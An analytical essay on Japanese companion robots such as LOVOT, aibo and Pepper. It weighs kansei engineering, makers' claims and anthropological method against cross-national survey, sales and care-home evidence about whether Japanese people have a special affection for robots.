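In 1991 the Japanese government launched a national project to develop simple, quantitative ways of measuring human sensory experience. Studies from this period produced devices that measured stress through hormones in saliva and skin temperature. Affective computing later relied on similar signs. Picard's company Empatica, for example, makes wristbands that track skin conductance and heart rate.

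Researchers in the two fields wanted the measurements for different reasons. Picard wanted computers to handle emotion and perhaps even to "have" it. *Kansei* engineers measured people to design things that would give them "comfort and pleasure", in Nagamachi's words. The 1985 report of the Namco-sponsored project on emotional robots also shows this difference. The project's members wanted a robot to read human emotions and have its own, much as Picard later did, but they also wanted it to fulfil people's emotional desires.

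Over time, *kansei* researchers put more weight on relationships. Yoshio Shimizu defined *kansei* in 1996 as an ability to take in information from the outside world and send it out, and he later added that culture nurtures it. In 2005 a committee of the Science Council of Japan described it as an ability to relate to other people and to the environment, and called it "the basic human capacity to shape society". The committee looked for emotion in what happens between people and their surroundings, rather than in expressions that all humans share, as Ekman did.

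White and Katsuno treat this as a real alternative. It is one as a body of ideas, but it is less clear that it produces different machines. The devices of the early 1990s could have come from an affective computing laboratory, and the committee's definition is so broad that it would fit almost any product that people enjoy using. The best evidence that it does produce different machines is LOVOT, which won an award for "cute" design from the Japan Society of Kansei Engineering in 2019, because so much of its body is there for comfort.

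One of the reviewers of White and Katsuno's essay was among the Japanese colleagues who saw self-orientalism in leaving the word *kansei* untranslated. White and Katsuno do translate the name of the field, as "affective engineering" in the essay and "sense engineering" in their 2021 article. This variation gives the field's founders a modest defence for keeping the Japanese word, since no single English translation has become standard. But a word can be awkward to translate without naming something that only Japanese people have.

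### Hayashi on diversity

Hayashi makes the national claim more explicitly when he describes the future. At an industry event in 2020, he told technologists and journalists that people had so far used "diversity" to refer to skin colour and gender. He suggested that the border between living and nonliving things might disappear in future. "Ultimate diversity leads to peace," he said, and he wanted to create such technology and "disseminate it from Japan". White reports in Anthropology News that GROOVE X took up the theme in its 2022 advertising for LOVOT 2.0.

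The legal scholar Inatani Tatsuhiko, who has spent several years working on legal codes for a society in which people and robots live together, has a view somewhat similar to Hayashi's. He thinks people should decide what kind of society they want, rather than what humans and machines essentially are, before dividing legal responsibility between them. Someone could accept this practical proposal while denying that robots are owed anything.

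White worries that including robots may come at the expense of people. Some ethnographers argue that official support for care robots gives more rights to machines than to foreign care workers, particularly those from Southeast Asia. White also cites James Wright, who studied Pepper in a care home and found that staff had to operate the robot. Wright concluded that care robots displace skills and direct human contact more than they replace workers.

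Hayashi does not propose to exclude anyone, and White does not show that people who welcome LOVOT become less willing to welcome migrants. The stronger objection is that a care worker is harmed when an official refuses her a visa or a landlord refuses her a flat, whereas nobody has shown that LOVOT can be harmed. By putting robots in the same series as race and gender, Hayashi draws on the moral force of claims by people who have suffered exclusion, and his company benefits if the public accepts the comparison.

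### When the maker is also the seller

GROOVE X has a financial stake in such claims. It lists a funding round of 4.35 billion yen in December 2017, with the state-backed Innovation Network Corporation of Japan as one of the lead investors. According to WIPO's *LOVOT*, the company bases its decision to patent an invention partly on whether it contributes directly to the product's attractiveness. Executives in the industry speak of a "three-month barrier", after which buyers tend to lose interest in a new robot. LOVOT owners pay a monthly fee, so a lasting bond is good for the company's revenue as well as for the owner.

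Hayashi's commercial motive affects what his statements can prove, though it doesn't make them false. He is a good source on his own intentions, and a reader can compare some of them with the robot, which does look like neither a person nor a familiar animal. His word is weak evidence that LOVOT strengthens people's power to love, because that claim is about owners and needs evidence from them.

Long fieldwork can also reveal things that advertising omits. GROOVE X's staff told White and Katsuno that expression reading was off, an awkward admission from a company whose robot is supposed to react to moods. People at Sony disagreed about what happens when an owner downloads an old aibo's data into a new body. Members of the current aibo team thought its spirit lived on indefinitely online, while a former employee told White that the new robot would be more like a "clone" than the "real thing".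 The current team's view suits a company that stores the data and sells the bodies, and White might not have heard the former employee's view if he had interviewed only current employees.

*A Feel for Technology* (2026), a study of university laboratories in Japan with fieldwork going back to 2011, describes a "symbiotic ethic" in how researchers on human–technology interfaces feel about the technologies they work with. Unlike companies that sell companion robots, these laboratories don't depend on customers renewing a subscription, though they do need funding. If their researchers also describe their work in terms of feeling and coexistence, a sales pitch is unlikely to be the whole explanation for such language.

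### Debunking the makers or learning from them

White calls his approach "reparative", a term from the literary theorist Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick, who contrasted reparative with "paranoid" reading. A paranoid reader expects to find power at work behind a text and sets out to expose it. A scholar who studies robots this way asks what an engineer's talk of heart conceals, while one who takes the reparative approach asks what the engineer has understood about feeling that scholars might have missed.

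White, De Antoni and Cook (2026), in *Affect As Cultural Critique*, ask whether fieldworkers might best respond to a puzzle by cultivating a feeling instead of formulating an answer. White and Katsuno had already tried this with the priest Ōi. At first they interrupted him to sort out his contradictions about whether robot dogs are alive. After many hours of conversation, they relaxed and began to enjoy the contradictions as he did. They came to think that people learn to sense life in a robot through practice and amusement.

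This discovery was useful because a skill, which anyone can acquire, offers an alternative to the idea that Japanese people inherit a belief in living machines. Someone who set out to refute a belief in robot souls might have missed it, since an owner can enjoy treating AIBO as alive without holding that belief. The discovery also supports the case for treating engineers as theorists, because Sony's engineers were already working with the idea of *seimeikan*, a robot's "sense of life", when White and Katsuno adopted it as a concept of their own.

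The case for debunking begins with what engineers don't notice, such as the gender roles that Robertson described to White. An anthropologist who listens to engineers as theorists will hear their theories, but engineers are unlikely to mention assumptions they have never questioned. Barnwell, in *Critical Affect*, defends suspicion more generally, arguing that people still need ways to verify what is true. Downing (2026), in *Against Affect*, questions whether we should idealise feeling at all and argues for a wider distribution of reason. Neither argument is about robots, but both apply with some force to a method that relies on feeling to study products designed to produce it.

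Borrowing from Sedgwick raises a further difficulty. *Reading in Dark Times* (Kalinka 2024) presents reparative reading as a means of "sustenance and survival" and as part of a queer politics, and challenges some of the ways later scholars have used it. A reading that helps vulnerable people find support does something different when it benefits the head of a well-funded company. White and Katsuno see part of this danger, warning that companies could exploit owners' care for their robots by collecting data about the owners' emotions, and that researchers may need to balance enchantment with caution.

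The reparative approach is better for finding out what makers mean by heart and why they build as they do, while suspicion is better for testing their claims about a robot's benefits or a nation's character. White used both in writing about Hayashi. He described the vision of robot-inclusive diversity in Hayashi's own terms, then asked whom it left out. He based that question on other researchers' studies of immigration and care work, which he could not have replaced by listening to Hayashi more sympathetically.

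## Evidence from surveys and from robots in use

For about twenty years, researchers have asked people in several countries the same questions about robots. Their results do not support the simple version of the idea that Japanese people have a special affection for robots.

### Early comparisons

In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people from seven countries the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, a questionnaire of 14 statements rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover talking to or working with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotion. The emotion statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions", come closest to measuring what people think of a robot with heart.

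The Japanese respondents were the most negative of the seven groups on emotion, averaging 2.84, compared with 2.77 for Americans and 2.49 for Germans. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese were "particularly concerned" about the emotional side of robots, but this overstates their results, because only the gap with Germany was statistically significant, and only just. The Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans about interacting with robots and about robots' social influence. Americans were the least negative on both.

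About half the respondents came from online forums for fans of Sony's robot dog, and the rest from universities. Fans were more positive overall and made up 60% of the Japanese group but only 38% of the German one. This could explain why the Japanese seemed more relaxed than the Germans about interacting with robots, but not their unease about emotion, which a larger share of fans would be expected to reduce.

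In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. They used a questionnaire and an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. In one round, participants press one key for humans or pleasant words and another for robots or unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings switch. If someone sorts faster when humans and pleasant words share a key, researchers infer that the person associates pleasantness more strongly with humans than with robots.

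The Japanese academics had much more experience of robots than the Americans, through reading, films, events and physical contact. On the questionnaire, both groups preferred people to robots. Because 95% of the Osaka group were male, against about half of the Indiana group, it matters how the men compared. Among them, the Japanese preference was weaker by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This difference disappeared in the timed test, where both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots. In a second timed test, both groups associated pictures of weapons more with robots than with people, and this association was stronger among the Americans.

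MacDorman and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of their own attitudes fall back on a popular view, and in Japan the popular view is that the country is friendly to robots. They had noticed something similar in earlier interviews with Japanese robotics researchers, who often gave Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots. None of the researchers admitted to believing in it personally, and each attributed the belief to other Japanese people.

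Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, later found much the same pattern with Dutch and Japanese participants. The Japanese were more positive on the questionnaire, but the timed test showed no national difference. Fewer than half of the 669 people recruited completed both parts, so the result is weak evidence about either public. MacDorman and colleagues warn that a timed test doesn't reveal what people "really" believe, because it can pick up associations from films or news that a person doesn't share.

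### Attitudes in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent survey suggests that Japanese people are fairly calm about robots. Hexagon, a measurement technology company, commissioned the survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries in late 2025 and reported it in *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026). In Japan, 35% said they worried that something might go wrong when they thought about robots. Only South Korea was lower, at 29%, while Germany was at 44% and the UK at 52%. Hexagon argues that people worry less where they see robots more often. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because 44% of Chinese adults were worried even though they were the most likely to have seen or used a robot, at 75%.

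Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 169 people in Japan and 176 in Germany a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre long and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. On a scale from 1 to 7, average acceptance was 5.44 in Japan and 5.74 in Germany. The Japanese reported more fear, a stronger sense of threat and less experience with robots. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted robots to be humanlike, which weighs somewhat against the idea that Japanese people particularly want machines with personality.

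Both the Japanese and the German respondents had a positive view of the robot, and the gap between them could partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. On most of the seven-point questions, positive or negative, the Japanese average was closer to the middle of the scale. The Japanese respondents reported less joy but also more fear. Respondents who avoided extreme answers would produce this pattern even if they felt the same about the robot as the Germans did.

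In a third survey, GFU, a German trade body for home electronics, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman questioned about 4,200 owners of household robots in August 2025. GFU's *Four in Ten Household Robots Are Already Considered Part of the Family* (2025) reports how many said their robot had a personality, felt like family, understood them or was enjoyable company. Each figure was between 63% and 66% in the United States and between 28% and 32% in Japan, the lowest of the four countries. Yet 49% of Japanese owners had named their robot, about the same as in Germany and more than in China.

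The type of robot people owned may partly explain the low attachment among Japanese respondents. According to the slides for GFU and Oliver Wyman's study *Binary hearts* (2025), 71% of people with a robotic pet or companion thought of it as family, compared with 28% of people with a robot vacuum cleaner. The Japanese figures are almost the same as those for vacuum cleaner owners across all four countries. If most of the Japanese respondents owned robot vacuum cleaners, their low attachment could have more to do with the type of robot than with living in Japan.

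Germany appears in four of these studies, so it allows a direct comparison with Japan:

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | University respondents and Aibo fans | Negative attitude to emotion in robots (1–5) | 2.84 | 2.49 |
| Bartneck and colleagues | University respondents and Aibo fans | Negative attitude to interacting with robots (1–5) | 1.75 | 2.10 |
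| Hexagon | Adults | Worry that something might go wrong | 35% | 44% |
| GFU | Owners of household robots | Four signs of attachment | 28–32% | 38–47% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Adults | Fear of a cleaning robot (1–7) | 2.77 | 2.21 |

Japan looks more comfortable with robots in two rows and less comfortable in the other three. A writer could cite a respectable survey to argue either that the Japanese love robots or that they fear them.

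### Why the surveys disagree

Translation is part of the problem. The scale that Bartneck and colleagues used was written in Japanese, and they had it translated into six other languages and back again over several rounds to check the wording. Even careful translation can't guarantee that the questions mean the same thing everywhere. A statement about robots that "really had emotions" may suggest something different to people whose everyday word for feeling also covers heart and mind. The emotion statements were also the least consistent part of the scale, meaning that people's answers to one predicted their answers to the others relatively poorly.

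People also have different machines in mind. Bartneck and colleagues did not define "robot" for their university respondents, while the forum members were presumably thinking of Aibo. MacDorman and colleagues used silhouettes of humanoids. Hexagon defined a robot as a machine that carries out tasks alone or with human guidance, but 76% of Chinese adults and 56% of British adults said they considered AI chatbots to be robots, so some of the worry Hexagon measured may be about software.

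People can also approve of robots without wanting one at home. Across the nine countries Hexagon surveyed, 63% of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, but only 46% with robots in the home. In Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 68% would prefer a robot for heavy lifting, but only 12% would choose one for caregiving. These figures combine all nine countries, so they don't show how much Japan differs.

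Researchers at Chiba University analysed answers from 1,122 actual or potential users of home-care robots in Japan. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports that people under 65 were the most willing to use one, both for themselves and for a relative. About 80% would share data such as voice recordings and vital signs with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share it with robotics companies. This is a problem for companies that want to improve companion robots with data from people's homes. When researchers compared Japan with Ireland and Finland, the factor that distinguished willing users in Japan was convenience, according to Chiba University, which is a practical reason that would apply equally to other household machines.

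Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) reports a poll on AI in general, in which 24.9% of Japanese respondents thought that more advanced AI would replace their friends and families and 65.1% thought it would not. The question was about what people expected, so some of those who said yes may have dreaded it.

### What people bought

Sales should be a tougher test than surveys, because buyers have to pay. Demand for Pepper was weak, and SoftBank halted production. If a general love of robots were enough to sell a humanoid for the home, Pepper should have sold well in Japan, where it had a famous maker and wide press coverage.

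Sony released its robot dog AIBO in 1999, stopped making it in 2006 and brought out a new version in 2018. Anthropology News describes middle-aged women who gathered to share stories and tricks, and who dismayed the engineers by dressing their dogs in clothes that got stuck in the moving joints. Such enthusiasm had not been enough to keep the first version in production, but a former Sony executive suggested at a service for the dogs that AIBO's popularity after production stopped was one reason for the relaunch.

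Small companion robots are now doing better. The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026), a Kyodo report from October, says that Aibo is still popular and describes several newer products. Casio sells Moflin, a pet robot that is supposed to become more expressive the more its owner strokes it, and has provided it to a Tokyo hospital to keep children company. In April, Yukai Engineering, the maker of Qoobo, began Japanese sales of Mirumi, which clips to a bag and moves its head when it senses sound or touch. Sharp planned to release a new version of Poketomo, a palm-sized talking meerkat robot, in December.

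The report gives no sales figures for any of these robots. It quotes a research firm's forecast that the global market will more than double between 2025 and 2032, to $7.37 billion, but a global forecast is weak evidence about Japanese households. The growing range of products shows that companies expect to find buyers, but not that most people want a robot, since a company can do good business with a small, devoted group of customers.

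Price and boredom limit demand for robots. In his review of Shawn Bender's *Feeling Machines* (2025), an ethnography of care robots in Japan, Denmark and Germany, Naonori Kodate observes that most care facilities and individuals can't afford the robots it features, which include AIBO and the robot seal Paro. Gentiane Venture, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, told the German Institute for Japanese Studies workshop that robots often bore people and that the real challenge is keeping their interest. Weak demand for Pepper therefore doesn't prove that Japanese people dislike robots, since someone may like the idea of a robot, as many survey respondents do, and still find a particular one too expensive or too dull.

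### Robots in care homes

James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) is an ethnography of attempts to automate the care of older people, including at a care home where he studied Pepper. It is a useful check on both surveys and sales because the people who work with a robot in a care home usually haven't chosen it. By observing the staff at work, Wright could see what a robot required of them, which a survey about willingness to use one would miss.

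The home still needed an employee to operate Pepper, and the robot took up part of that employee's attention. In Wright's account, this is how robots displace skills and human contact without replacing anyone. Knowing how to encourage a reluctant resident matters less if the job becomes supervising a robot that does the encouraging. At the workshop, Wright also said that care robots had done little to relieve the shortage of care workers.

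Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports a more favourable study, which found that robots helped nursing homes with their staffing problems and did not reduce the quality of care. Its findings match Wright's in that robots haven't replaced workers, but differ on whether robots make the remaining work easier or worse.

The two findings may partly concern different things, since a home can keep its staff and its standard of care while employees lose some of the contact with residents that they valued. "Care robot" is also a broad term, and a machine that helps someone out of bed raises different problems from one that leads a singalong. Wright's work is good evidence of how a robot changes a job, but it covers a single home, so it can't establish what happens in most homes. It still counts against the idea that Japanese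 people readily accept any robot, because the staff he observed had practical reasons to find one a burden.

### Owners and the sense of life

In 2021, White and Katsuno published a study of people who gave their AIBO robot dogs a Buddhist memorial service as members of the family. Gray uses White and Katsuno's idea of *seimeikan*, the sense of life that people learn to feel in a robot, to explain how an owner's attachment can grow over several years.

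The owner is a retirement-age man in Tokyo who lives with his wife and a LOVOT called SAKURA. He got the robot during the pandemic and worried that he might not be able to "continue to pour love" into it. Four years later, he said he couldn't imagine life without her. When Gray asked whether SAKURA had a heart, he said he felt it, but that it was "created by the computer".

The early survey by Bartneck and colleagues gives some support for this. Among people who had played with Aibo, those who did so more often were more positive about emotion in robots, while owning one made no difference. We would expect this result if the sense of life comes from practice, but also if people who like the idea of emotional robots play with them more, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

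All of these people chose to spend time with robots, so they don't represent the Japanese public, and they don't always claim to. Aya, the LOVOT fan whom White met, told him that in future perhaps one or two people in ten might have relationships with things like LOVOT, as CASTAC reports. She meant this as an exciting prediction, but it leaves out at least eight people in ten. SAKURA's owner did make a national claim, telling Gray that the tendency to recognise such things as family may be stronger in Japan than elsewhere. He can describe his own feelings well, but he had no way to compare them with those of owners abroad. The GFU survey allowed that comparison for household robots in general, and it found the opposite.

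He was also an ambassador for Robot Friendly, a grassroots scheme that began in 2020. Its founder, Tomomi Ota, has lived with a Pepper since 2014. Shops and cafés that admit robots display a blue sticker showing a girl and a small robot, with the words "You can enter with your robot". Ambassadors recruit new venues, and the scheme also organises whole neighbourhoods, including restaurants and transport, so that people can enjoy the journey as well as the destination. Ota calls people with robots "Robot Partners" rather than owners or users.

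Gray treats the scheme as a way of preparing society to live with robots, but it is also good evidence of current attitudes to robots. Ota's scheme addresses a practical problem. People who are happy with their robots at home hesitate to take them out because they don't know whether the café will let them in, whether other customers will complain or whether there will be anywhere for the robot to sit. The people in Japan who are fondest of robots evidently don't assume that everyone around them feels the same way.
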